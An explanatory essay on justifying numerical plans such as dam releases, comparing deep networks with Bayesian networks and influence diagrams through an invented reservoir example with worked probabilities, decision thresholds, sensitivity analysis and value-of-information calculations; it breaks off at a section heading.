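# Interpretable Simple Models Versus Deep Networks for Justifying Complex Numerical Plans

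## What a numerical plan is and what justifying it requires

A numerical plan is a set of quantities for someone to act on, such as the amount of water to release from a dam, the dose of a drug, or the rate at which an aircraft should climb. Some plans are fixed schedules, such as a week of daily water releases. Others are policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation. Under a policy, the release on a given day depends on the lake's level and the forecast. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of simulated control problems, includes a dam operated by a policy. At each step, a controller takes in the state of the reservoir and returns one number, the amount of water to release per unit of time.

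Such numbers can come from a deep network, which is a neural network with many layers of learned weights, or from a small probabilistic model, such as a Bayesian network. The deep network may find the better plan, but the small model can make it easier to see why a plan is good. This matters because most plans need approval from someone who has to answer for them to somebody else. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) describes facility managers who must justify their decisions to a building's owner, even though a learned controller that turns sensor readings into settings may give them no insight into its reasoning.

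In an invented example, the operator of a reservoir above a town must decide how much water to release before a forecast storm arrives. The town may flood if she releases too little, but if she releases too much and the storm turns aside, the district loses water it will want in the summer.

Real operators face the same choice. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 1997 scheme for Lake Como in Italy that weighs the long-term expected loss of water against the short-term expected losses from a flood. The scheme uses the forecast's full probability distribution instead of treating a single predicted value as certain.

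### Predictions, effects and objectives

Any such plan depends on predictions of what will happen, beliefs about what the actions will do, and an objective that defines how good or bad each result would be. People often fail to separate these, which causes a lot of confusion about whether a plan has been justified.

Two toy decisions in Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues' *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) separate prediction from effect. One person sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Another faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the decision then changes the payoff by

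dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term requires a prediction, because the value of carrying an umbrella depends on whether it rains. The second requires causal knowledge, because ∂Y/∂X₀ is the amount by which the decision changes the outcome. Umbrellas do not affect the rain, so their second term is zero. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so its first term is zero. Most numerical plans require both prediction and causal knowledge. In the invented reservoir example, the release does not affect the storm, but it does change the level of the lake and of the river below the dam.

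A prediction can be accurate and still mislead if it ignores how a plan would change current practice. *From algorithms to action*, on cancer care, points out that predictions of patients' outcomes rest on an unstated assumption that doctors will keep treating patients as they always have. A new treatment policy violates that assumption. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts an example from Caruana and colleagues, whose model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed attention would have taken that treatment away.

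The objective is also a separate matter, as it is in expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the theory as using one function to assign probabilities and another to assign values to consequences. *MARLIN* (2025), a learning system for managing several reservoirs at once, gives an example of the second function. Its objective covers safety, supply, ecology and efficiency. The safety part includes a weight for the flood risk at each reservoir, meant to reflect the priority of populated areas, and an engineer cannot determine that weight from rainfall records.

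Two planners can therefore agree on every prediction and still choose different numbers. Weather forecasting provides a simple example. Suppose protection against an event costs C, and being unprotected loses L if the event occurs. If the event has probability p, the expected loss without protection is pL, so protection is worthwhile when pL exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, in which users whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10% should act and users with a higher ratio should not. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses the same rule to put a value on six-hour forecasts of extreme rain.

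That is a yes-or-no decision, but the same reasoning can set an amount when applied one unit at a time. Suppose each unit of protection costs C and each unit of shortfall causes a loss of L. Another unit is worth buying as long as the probability of needing it exceeds C/L. A planner whose ratio is one tenth keeps buying until the chance of a shortfall drops to 10%, while a planner whose ratio is three tenths stops at 30%. Both used the same forecast and neither made a mistake, so a better forecast would not settle the difference between them.

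### What a deep network computes

A deep network takes in a list of numbers, such as the current water level and the forecast rainfall for each of the next several hours. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, until the last layer outputs the plan. Training sets the weights by starting with arbitrary values and repeatedly making small changes that reduce the error on past examples or raise the score in a simulator.

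The calculation need not be secret, and anyone who has the weights can repeat it and get the same release to the last decimal place. It is hard to explain because its intermediate quantities have no names. A weight in the fourth layer sets how strongly one unnamed quantity affects another, and its effect on the final number depends on thousands or millions of other weights. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, trace the problem to these hidden features, which give the network its power because training finds better features than people had managed to define by hand. Researchers had by then matched some of them to recognisable things, such as edges in an image, but nobody knew what many of the others denoted.

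A linear model multiplies each named input by one weight and adds the results, so the sign and size of a weight tell a reader how the output would change if that input changed. However, *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) remarks that the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, and Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

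### Transparency, explanation and justification

Lipton describes two kinds of approach to making a model understandable. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works, such as a verbal account, a picture of which inputs mattered, or a list of similar past cases.

Lipton describes transparency at three levels. A person may be able to step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, or each input, weight and step may have an intuitive meaning. The training method can also be transparent, for example if it provably always settles on a single solution. The first two levels matter most to somebody who has to approve a plan, and they give a workable definition. A transparent model is one whose variables, numbers and steps a competent person can inspect and recompute. Size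 makes a model less transparent. Lipton argues that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so choosing a particular technique does little to guarantee transparency.

Weld and Bansal make a similar distinction between two options for a builder. The first is to use a model that is intelligible in itself, which lets the user see exactly what the model does, though it may perform worse. The second is to keep the complex model and map it to a simpler one that people can read, usually a surrogate model. This works with whatever system currently performs best, but the simple account inherently differs from how the complex system operates. Weld and Bansal ask how a user can know that the account leaves out nothing important, and they propose letting the user keep asking questions. This helps but does not remove the difference,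 since the replies come from simplifications too.

Both divisions are about understanding a system. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), an explanation shows why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) similarly distinguishes "why" questions from "why should" questions.

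The distinction dates from the expert systems of the 1980s, as does the worry that a justification can deceive. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces the distinction to XPLAIN, a program Swartout described in 1983, and warns that people may accept an assurance that a system draws on the best physicians in the country even when the assurance isn't genuine. Weld and Bansal cite a psychological finding that increases this danger: merely presenting an explanation for a claim leads people to think the claim is more likely to be true. It therefore seems best to reserve "justification" for grounds that would make it more probable, to a person who checked them, that the plan is good, regardless of whether they reassure anybody.

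### A clear account of a bad plan, and a good plan without an account

A plan can be fully explained without being justified at all. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case based on realistic medical assumptions. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Because fast-growing tumours shorten life, the centre treats only patients with slow-growing tumours.

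The rule has a single input with an obvious meaning, a doctor can apply it in her head, and one sentence can accurately explain any decision it produces. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the rule withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who would not. Checking the predictions afterwards does not expose the error. Untreated patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, which widens the gap between the groups, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before. The plan is bad despite its complete and true explanation, because nobody established what the treatment does for each group.

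Transparency still helps here, because an oncologist who reads the rule can object to it at once, as Caruana and colleagues could question the asthma pattern once they saw it. But she relies on knowledge that the model does not contain.

A plan can also be good when nobody can describe the process that produced it. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) mentions moves by the Go-playing program AlphaGo whose reasons no one could fully reconstruct. On Lipton's view, people are similar, because we may decide by one process and explain our decisions by another.

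Fair division shows that a justification does not always require such a reconstruction. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) counts pointing out that a division is envy-free as a justification for it. The people involved can check this by looking at the shares, whether the division was made by an algorithm, a judge or a coin toss.

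A release of water has no property that one can check so easily. To judge whether the number is good, the checker needs some kind of model of what is likely to happen, what the release will change and how much each result matters. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) suggests that a planner's choice is justified if it proves better, or at least no worse, than what the user would have chosen. In the invented reservoir, the operator could compare a deep network's number with her own by working out the expected cost of each from probabilities and costs that she can read, without having to examine the network's internal workings.

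The comparison is only as good as what goes into it, and it covers one number on one day. An approver who signs off a policy needs such comparisons across the situations that the policy will meet, or else has to check each number as it comes. (A long record of good results is another possible ground, with difficulties of its own.)

### What an approver may ask

Fox and colleagues list questions people ask planning software, and most also apply to numerical plans. For someone who must approve such a plan, these reduce to four: why this number, why not another, what does the plan assume, and what would change it?

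The question "Why this number?" sounds the simplest but is easy to answer badly. Fox and colleagues observe that saying the number brought the plan closer to its goal only states the obvious. The person asking wants to learn something she doesn't know. In one of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, which looks pointless until one learns that the evening peak would leave no room to do it. For a release of water, an adequate answer would name the risk that the number reduces and what is lost in return.

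People who question a plan often want to know why it was chosen over another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports a user study in which 89.9% of participants' questions about plans were contrastive in this way, including questions that did not name the alternative. An answer has to state the criterion it uses to compare the plans. One plan may take longer but cost less than another, and which is better depends on the relative value of time and money. If the approver is concerned about safety but the planner minimised cost, showing her the lower cost will not answer her objection, though it will reveal that her objective differs from the planner's.

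The third question is about premises. Weld and Bansal stress that a provably correct planning algorithm can still produce a disastrous plan, because the proof assumes an incomplete description of the actions and goals. An approver can challenge a premise only if she can find it. In the invented reservoir example, the premises would include the forecast probabilities, but also things nobody thinks to write down, such as whether the gates will open fully.

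The rule of costs and losses makes it clear what would change the plan, because a change in the forecast reverses the decision only if it crosses C/L. If C/L is 10%, a forecast that falls from 12% to 8% reverses the decision, and one that falls from 60% to 40% does not. The question comes up again when something unexpected happens while the plan is under way and the operator wants to know whether the plan depended on it not happening.

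The operator can get part of this last answer from a deep network alone by changing an input, running the network again and reading the new number. This shows her when the network's output would change, but to learn when the release ought to change, she still needs the probabilities, the effects and the costs.

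## How a Bayesian network arrives at a plan

A Bayesian network can supply those probabilities in a form the operator can read. It is a graph of named variables joined by arrows, and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point directly to it. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Adding decisions and costs turns the network into an influence diagram, which can rank actions.

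Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, presented these networks as a model of human reasoning. He observed that people judge quickly and reliably how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a given complication, but find it very hard to judge how likely many things are to be true together. People who hesitate to give a number will also readily say whether one thing is relevant to another. An expert can therefore draw the arrows first and fill in small tables afterwards, without judging a long combination of events. Pearl and Russell (2010), in a handbook article with the same title, trace models of this general kind, which are older than the name, to the geneticist Sewall Wright.

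### Eight numbers instead of fifteen

The invented reservoir has four uncertain variables, each with two values. The storm is severe or mild, the forecasters issue a warning or don't, the soil is saturated or dry, and the inflow to the lake is high or low. Arrows run from the storm to the warning, from the storm to the inflow, and from the soil to the inflow. These are the tables, with invented numbers throughout:

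| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storm | none | 0.2 |
| Warning | storm | 0.9 if severe; 0.2 if mild |
| Saturated soil | none | 0.5 |
| High inflow | storm, soil | 0.9 if severe and saturated; 0.5 if severe and dry; 0.2 if mild and saturated; 0.05 if mild and dry |

The network needs eight numbers in total. Listing the probability of every combination of the four two-valued variables would take 15, because there are 16 combinations and the last probability follows from the others, since they all add up to 1. The difference grows quickly as variables are added. A network of 20 two-valued variables with at most three parents each needs at most 160 numbers, while the full list needs 1,048,575.

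The missing arrows reduce how many numbers the model needs, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. Because no arrow joins the warning to the inflow, the model assumes that the warning gives no information about the inflow beyond what it indicates about the storm and what is already known about the soil. If forecasters issued warnings more readily when the ground was wet, that assumption would be false, and the operator would have to add an arrow from the soil to the warning and two more numbers.

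The tables determine the probability of any complete combination of values through one formula:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = product over all i of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Pearl points out that this product is a consistent set of probabilities, from which one can recover every number that the expert originally supplied. For the invented reservoir it becomes

P(storm, warning, soil, inflow) = P(storm) × P(warning | storm) × P(soil) × P(inflow | storm, soil)

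The chance of a severe storm, a warning, saturated soil and high inflow all together is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.081.

### From a warning to the chance of high inflow

Inference means working out the probability of some variables from the observed values of others. Suppose the forecasters issue a warning and the operator wants the probability of high inflow. A warning and high inflow can occur together in four ways:

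| Storm | Soil | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Saturated | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Severe | Dry | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Mild | Saturated | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Mild | Dry | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.004 |

These add up to 0.146. The overall probability of a warning is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Dividing 0.146 by 0.34 gives a 0.429 probability of high inflow after a warning, up from 0.24 before it.

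The same numbers show how strongly a warning indicates a severe storm. The forecasters warn of 90% of severe storms, but after a warning the chance of a severe storm is only 53% (0.18/0.34), because mild storms are four times as common and some of them also set off warnings.

Here the inference runs against the arrow from storm to warning, then along the arrow from storm to inflow. Inference can also run between two causes of the same effect. Storm and soil are independent in this network until someone observes the inflow. After a warning and a high inflow, the chance that the storm was severe is 86%. If the operator then learns that the ground was dry, it rises to 92%, because a mild storm on dry ground is unlikely to produce so much water. If she learns that the ground was saturated, it falls to 84%. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) shows the same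 effect in a medical network, where confirming tuberculosis lowers the probability of lung cancer in a patient known to have one or the other.

### Adding the release and its costs

Howard and Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the late 1970s. According to *From the Guest Editor…* (Horvitz, 2005), their paper circulated for decades only as a 1981 technical report, until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it. The printed version, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), describes a notation formal enough for a computer and easily understood by people of all backgrounds. Derks and de Waal, however, say the workings of the underlying Bayesian networks are complicated to most end-users.

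Under the conventions in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013), ovals stand for uncertain variables, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for the values the decision maker cares about. An arrow into an oval means what it meant before, but an arrow into a rectangle shows what the decision maker will have observed before she decides.

In the invented example, the operator can make no release, a partial release or a full release. An arrow runs from the warning to the release because she hears the forecast before she acts. A new variable, flood, has the inflow and the release as its parents. With high inflow, the probability of a flood is 0.8 after no release, 0.3 after a partial release and 0.05 after a full one. With low inflow, it is zero. A flood counts as a loss of 100 units, a partial release as a loss of 10 because of the lost water, and a full release as a loss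 of 25.

If p is the probability of high inflow, the expected costs are

- no release: 100 × 0.8p = 80p
- partial release: 10 + 100 × 0.3p = 10 + 30p
- full release: 25 + 100 × 0.05p = 25 + 5p

After a warning, p is 0.429 and a partial release is cheapest, at 22.9. The other rows follow in the same way, including those for an operator who has also measured the soil:

| What the operator knows | p | No release | Partial | Full | Cheapest |
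|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.429 | 34.4 | 22.9 | 27.1 | Partial |
| Warning, saturated soil | 0.571 | 45.6 | 27.1 | 27.9 | Partial |
| Warning, dry soil | 0.288 | 23.1 | 18.6 | 26.4 | Partial |
| No warning | 0.142 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 25.7 | None |
| No warning, saturated soil | 0.221 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 26.1 | Partial |
| No warning, dry soil | 0.064 | 5.1 | 11.9 | 25.3 | None |

The last column is a policy, and the operator can check any row of it with a pocket calculator.

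Larger diagrams need a systematic method. *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 2013) describes the original method, which unfolds the diagram into a tree of every possible sequence of events and choices. It then works back from the end of the tree, averaging the costs at each chance event and keeping the best option at each choice. Shachter later found a way to solve the diagram directly by removing one node at a time. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) shows that the algorithms for ordinary Bayesian networks can also solve influence diagrams. Plans with many steps are harder still, because each choice changes the situation for the next one.

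An approver might find it odd that the partial release after a warning isn't the best action for either kind of storm. If the operator knew that the storm was severe, a full release would cost 28.5 and a partial one 31. If she knew it was mild, releasing nothing would cost 10 and a partial release 13.75. Because she doesn't know, the partial release has the lowest expected cost, as it does tolerably in both cases. A severe storm is more likely after a warning, but a planner who treated it as certain would order a full release and raise the expected cost from 22.9 to 27.1.

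### The two points at which the best release changes

All three expected costs depend on the forecast only through p, so the operator can find the values of p at which the cheapest action changes. No release and a partial release cost the same when

80p = 10 + 30p, which gives p = 10/50 = 0.2

and a partial and a full release cost the same when

10 + 30p = 25 + 5p, which gives p = 15/25 = 0.6

She should release nothing when p is below 0.2, make a partial release between 0.2 and 0.6, and make a full release above 0.6. Each threshold is the cost-loss ratio used in weather forecasting, applied to one more step of protection. A partial release costs 10 and reduces the expected flood loss by 50p. A full release costs another 15 and reduces the expected loss by only another 25p, so it is worthwhile only at a much higher probability.

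The operator can use these two numbers to explain to an approver why she chose a partial release. Given the warning, the chance of high inflow is 43%. The release cuts the expected flood loss from 34.4 to 12.9, but the district gives up water worth 10.

If the approver asks why she didn't release more, she can answer that a full release would cut the expected loss by another 10.7 but cost another 15. Even if a full release removed all risk of flooding, it would cost 25, more than the expected total of 22.9 for the release she chose. An approver who still wants a full release must either believe that some number in the model is wrong or think a flood is worse than 100 units. If a flood counted as 150, the upper threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and a full release would have the lowest expected total cost on the same forecast.

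The assumptions are the table entries, the costs, the missing arrows and anything the diagram leaves out, such as the chance that the gates stay shut. An approver who raises that possibility can have it added. If the gates fail one time in twenty, and no water leaves the lake when they do, the expected cost of ordering a partial release rises to 23.5 and that of ordering a full release to 27.5, so the ranking of the three actions stays the same.

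The plan would change if new information took p below 0.2 or above 0.6. After the warning, learning that the soil is saturated raises p only to 0.571, and learning that it is dry lowers p only to 0.288, so neither finding would change the plan. Explaining this in words that an approver will follow is a separate task, but the numbers needed for it are already available.

### How wrong the numbers could be

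The table entries come from records or from someone's judgement, and some will be wrong. Sensitivity analysis shows how much an error in an entry matters by changing that entry and tracking the effect on the result.

The effect has a simple form. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, set out a proof that any probability inferred from a network is one linear function of a given table entry divided by another:

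y = (αx + β) / (γx + δ)

Here x is the entry, y is the inferred probability, and the four constants depend on the rest of the network. When x changes, the other probabilities in its row of the table must shrink or grow in proportion so that the row still adds up to 1. Trying different values for every entry could take thousands of runs of the network. Kjærulff and van der Gaag found a way to obtain the constants for all the entries at once from three passes through the network.

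Take x to be the false-alarm rate in the invented example, which is the chance of a warning before a mild storm. Then

P(high inflow | warning) = (0.1x + 0.126) / (0.8x + 0.18)

At x = 0.2 this gives 0.429, as before. Setting it equal to 0.6 gives x = 0.047, and setting it equal to 0.2 gives x = 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The partial release therefore stays cheapest after a warning for any false-alarm rate above about 5%. Repeating the exercise for other numbers, one at a time, gives these ranges:

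| Number in the invented example | Value used | Range in which a partial release stays cheapest after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe storm | 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.51 |
| Chance of a warning before a mild storm | 0.2 | 0.05 to 1 |
| Chance of saturated soil | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Chance of high inflow from a severe storm on dry soil | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Chance of a flood after high inflow and a partial release | 0.3 | 0 to 0.40 |
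| Cost of a flood | 100 | 47 to 140 |

An approver with time to question only one number should choose the 0.3, the chance of flooding after a partial release. If that chance were 0.45, a full release would be cheaper, whereas the weather forecast could be badly wrong without changing the plan. The approver should ask an engineer who knows the river below the dam.

Analysts often rank a network's numbers by how far they move a probability. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) does this for small businesses with tornado diagrams, where a longer bar means a stronger influence, and finds that the cost of a new security system contributes most to a firm's financial barriers. That ranking can mislead someone who has to choose an action. In the invented reservoir, raising the chance of saturated soil from 0 to 1 raises the probability of high inflow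 after a warning from 0.288 to 0.571. The chance of saturated soil would therefore have a long bar, even though no value of it changes the release.

The slope of the curve at the present value can also mislead. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) explains that *GeNIe*, a program for building such networks, computes this slope as its basic measure of sensitivity. In the invented example, the slope is −0.72 at a false-alarm rate of 0.2. An analyst who extended a straight line from there would estimate that eliminating false alarms would raise the probability of high inflow to only 0.573, short of the 0.6 that justifies a full release. The true figure is 0.7, because the curve steepens as false alarms become rare. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) warns that an entry with a small slope can still have a considerable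 effect if its value lies near the bend of the curve.

A small change in one of a Bayesian network's probabilities can change the plan it supports. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) examines a network for diagnosing pneumonia in patients on ventilators, with 30 variables for each day. In the paper's example, a doctor withholds treatment if the probability of pneumonia is below 0.12, treats at once if it is above 0.64, and orders more tests in between. For one patient on the fourth day, the probability was 0.134, so the doctor would order tests. That result depended on the network's estimate that a patient with pneumonia has a 0.7 chance of a raised white-cell count. If the true value were below 0.676, the doctor would have withheld treatment without ordering more tests.

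The invented reservoir has a similar weak point when the operator gets a warning and finds the soil saturated. The partial release has an expected cost only 0.7 units lower than the full release, and the full release would be better if the false-alarm rate were below 0.169. However, a wrong choice near this threshold does limited damage, because the two actions have nearly the same expected cost there. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1, the partial release would cost 30.5 units and the full release 28.4. The operator's regret, the extra expected cost of following her plan instead of the best one, would be 2.1 units.

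Ranges found for one entry at a time don't cover errors in several entries at once. Suppose the chance of a severe storm is 0.3, the false-alarm rate is 0.15 and the chance of a flood after a partial release is 0.35. Each value lies within its range in the table, but together they make a full release cheaper after a warning, at 27.7 against 28.9. Kjærulff and van der Gaag extend their method to such cases, though each additional entry that varies can double the number of constants.

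Researchers have disagreed about how much errors in the tables matter. Experiments by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues suggested that Bayesian networks are insensitive to such errors. Kjærulff and van der Gaag, who describe those experiments, object that they averaged over many cases, which hides the cases where an error does harm. They cite a study by Coupé and colleagues with real patients that found high sensitivities. The reservoir example partly supports their objection. The same error in the false-alarm rate is harmless after a warning alone but changes the plan when the soil is also saturated, so an approver needs the analysis for her specific situation.

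### What another measurement is worth

An operator who is unsure can also wait for more information or pay for it. Shachter defines the value of information as the difference between the decision problem's value with an observation and its value without it. Only the arrows into the decision change, so both calculations use the same tables and costs.

Without the warning service, the operator of the invented reservoir would have p = 0.24 for every storm and would always make a partial release, at an expected cost of 17.2. With the service, her expected cost is 22.9 after a warning, which comes 34% of the time, and 11.4 otherwise, for an average of 15.3. The service therefore lowers her expected cost by 1.9 units per storm.

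A better forecast of the storm's severity would be worth more, but never more than 3.5 units. An operator who always knew which storm was coming would pay 28.5 in a severe storm and 10 in a mild one, an average of 13.7, which is 3.5 less than with no forecast at all. *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams* (2013) applies the same reasoning to an oil prospector, for whom no market prediction can be worth more than perfect knowledge of the market.

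Measuring the soil is worth nothing after a warning. The result can move p to 0.288 or 0.571, but a partial release is the best choice at both values, so the measurement wouldn't change the operator's decision. Without a warning, the measurement is worth 0.53 units, because saturated soil would lead her to make a partial release instead of none.

Derks and de Waal recommend a related measure, the same-decision probability, for deciding whether one is ready to act. It is the chance that the decision would stay the same if the unknown facts were known. For the soil, it is 100% after a warning and 50% without one. The 50% might alarm an approver, since a simple measurement has an even chance of overturning the plan. But the value of information is low: measuring would save only about half a unit on average, so the operator should go ahead without the measurement if it costs more than that.

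The calculation works only for unknowns that the decision does not affect because, as Shachter notes, a decision maker cannot observe anything her decision affects until she has decided. The operator can calculate the value of knowing the storm or the inflow in advance, but not the value of knowing whether the town will flood, because the flooding depends on her release.

### When the tables and the arithmetic grow

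The invented reservoir example is small enough to work out by hand, partly because every variable has only two values. A conditional probability table needs a row for every combination of the parents' values, so its length grows exponentially with the number of parents. Inflow has two parents, so its table has four rows, but with ten two-valued parents it would have 1,024.

Numerical plans usually need fine measurements, which make the tables much larger. If the operator recorded storm, soil and inflow on ten-point scales, the inflow table would have 100 rows with nine free numbers in each, or 900 in total. Adding snowmelt and the upstream river level as parents, also on ten-point scales, would raise the total to 90,000. Most combinations of parent values will never have occurred in the records, and no approver will read all the numbers. The builder can replace the table with a formula, which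 keeps the model short but assumes a particular shape for the relationship between inflow and its parents.

Inference also gets harder. Cooper (1990) showed in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference is NP-hard in general, so no exact method can be fast on every network unless a whole class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable turns out to be easy. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) cites a proof by Roth that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

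These results concern the worst case, and many networks are far from it. The difficulty depends mostly on how densely the arrows connect the variables. In the invented reservoir, only one path joins any two variables, and Pearl showed that in such networks new evidence can spread to every variable in a single pass. A single pass is not enough when the network has loops. Suppose the operator adds the season, because wet seasons bring both severe storms and saturated soil. Storm and inflow then have two paths between them, one direct and one through the season and the soil. Pearl handles this by doing the calculation once assuming a wet season and once assuming a dry one, then combining the two results according to their probabilities. Each further variable treated this way multiplies the number of runs.

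Treewidth measures how tangled a network's connections are. It is low when the graph resembles a tree and high when every node connects to every other. The standard exact method takes time that grows modestly with the size of the network but exponentially with its treewidth, and *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports that treewidth has remained a determining factor for the exact algorithms developed since. A builder can keep treewidth low by leaving out weak connections, but this introduces independence claims that are only roughly true.

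### Arrows and causes

In his 1985 paper, Pearl takes an arrow to mean that one variable directly influences another. The probabilities alone don't require that reading. In the invented example, one could reverse the arrow from storm to warning. The warning would then have a probability of 0.34, and the severe storm would have a probability of 0.529 after a warning and 0.030 without one. The new network has the same number of entries and gives exactly the same probability to every combination of events, so no amount of weather data could show which network is right. Yet anyone who read the reversed arrow as a cause would conclude that preventing warnings would cut the chance of a severe storm from 20% to 3%.

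Some users of these diagrams avoid causal language for this reason. According to a textbook appendix, also called *Influence Diagrams*, Howard came to prefer the term "relevance". *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) points out that in many fields people know which facts are statistically relevant to each other without clearly understanding the causes.

Relevance is enough for predicting the inflow, but choosing the release also takes causal knowledge. The flood probabilities have to describe the effect of the release itself, which past records can hide, as they did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. If earlier operators made full releases only when the lake was close to overflowing, floods would have followed full releases more often than the 0.05 in the table, and a network fitted to those records would make releasing water look dangerous. The 0.3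 for a partial release, on which the plan depends most, could be distorted in the same way. To check it, the approver needs to find out how the engineer arrived at it, and in particular whether the engineer accounted for the lake levels at the time of those earlier releases.

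## Explaining a Bayesian network to the people who must approve the plan

An approver can confirm that every sum in a Bayesian network is correct and still think the answer looks wrong. Once she accepts the probabilities, she can usually compare the costs of the actions easily, so she tends to have more trouble understanding how the evidence changed those probabilities. The calculation adds up every possible combination of events, whereas a person usually follows one chain of events or compares a few stories. Derks and de Waal note that the results of probabilistic reasoning can seem counter-intuitive or wrong. An approver who cannot see why a result holds has to take it on trust, as she would with a deep network.

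### Explaining away

Researchers call it "explaining away" when evidence for one cause of an observed effect makes another cause less likely, as saturated soil made a severe storm less likely in the invented reservoir. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013), which dates from 1990, gives the example of Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy.

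In their example, the chance of a cold is 0.08 and the chance that the house has a cat is 0.1. A cat causes an allergy attack with probability 0.8. A cold and an allergy attack each cause sneezing with probability 0.9, and nothing else does. Sneezing raises the chance of a cold from 8% to 52%. Suppose Harry then learns that he is certainly having an allergy attack. He would sneeze with probability 0.99 if he also had a cold and 0.9 if he didn't, so

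P(cold | sneezing, allergy) = (0.08 × 0.99) / (0.08 × 0.99 + 0.92 × 0.9) = 0.087

The chance of a cold is almost back where it started. The allergy doesn't prevent colds, but it accounts for the sneezing, which was the reason to suspect one.

Indirect evidence works in the same way. In the example, cats and dogs both leave paw prints, and only dogs bark. The paper's probabilities give these results:

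| What Harry knows | Chance of a cold |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8% |
| He is sneezing | 52% |
| He is sneezing and there are paw prints on the furniture | 27% |
| He also hears a small dog barking next door | 45% |

When Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, most easily got the direction of each change right. They used words and hardly ever numbers. People can therefore follow explaining away fairly easily in a familiar story, although without the story it sounds absurd that a barking dog makes a cold more likely. An approver is more likely to have trouble when the variables are unfamiliar or the size of the change matters.

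The direction can also reverse. For two independent causes A and B of an observed effect C, Henrion and Druzdzel prove that explaining away occurs exactly when

P(C | A and B) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

In Harry's case the left side is 0.99 × 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9. The inequality can reverse when an effect needs both causes. For example, when there is smoke, evidence of flammable material can make a source of ignition more likely. The arrows are the same in both cases, so an approver cannot tell from the graph which pattern applies. In the invented reservoir, the pattern between storm and soil would reverse if one table entry, the chance of high inflow from a mild storm on dry soil, rose from 0.05 to above 0.11.

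Sember and Zukerman (2013), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, describe another result that people don't expect. A variable has three possible values, and other evidence has almost ruled out the third. New information about the variable's causes then raises the support for the first value from 0.30 to 0.33 and for the second from 0.38 to 0.46. The probability of the first value falls from 45% to 43% despite its increased support, because support for the second, its only serious competitor, grew more. Their program works out what the user probably expected. If the result matches that expectation, the program gives a one-line reason. Otherwise, it explains which competing value caused the surprise.

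### Four things to explain

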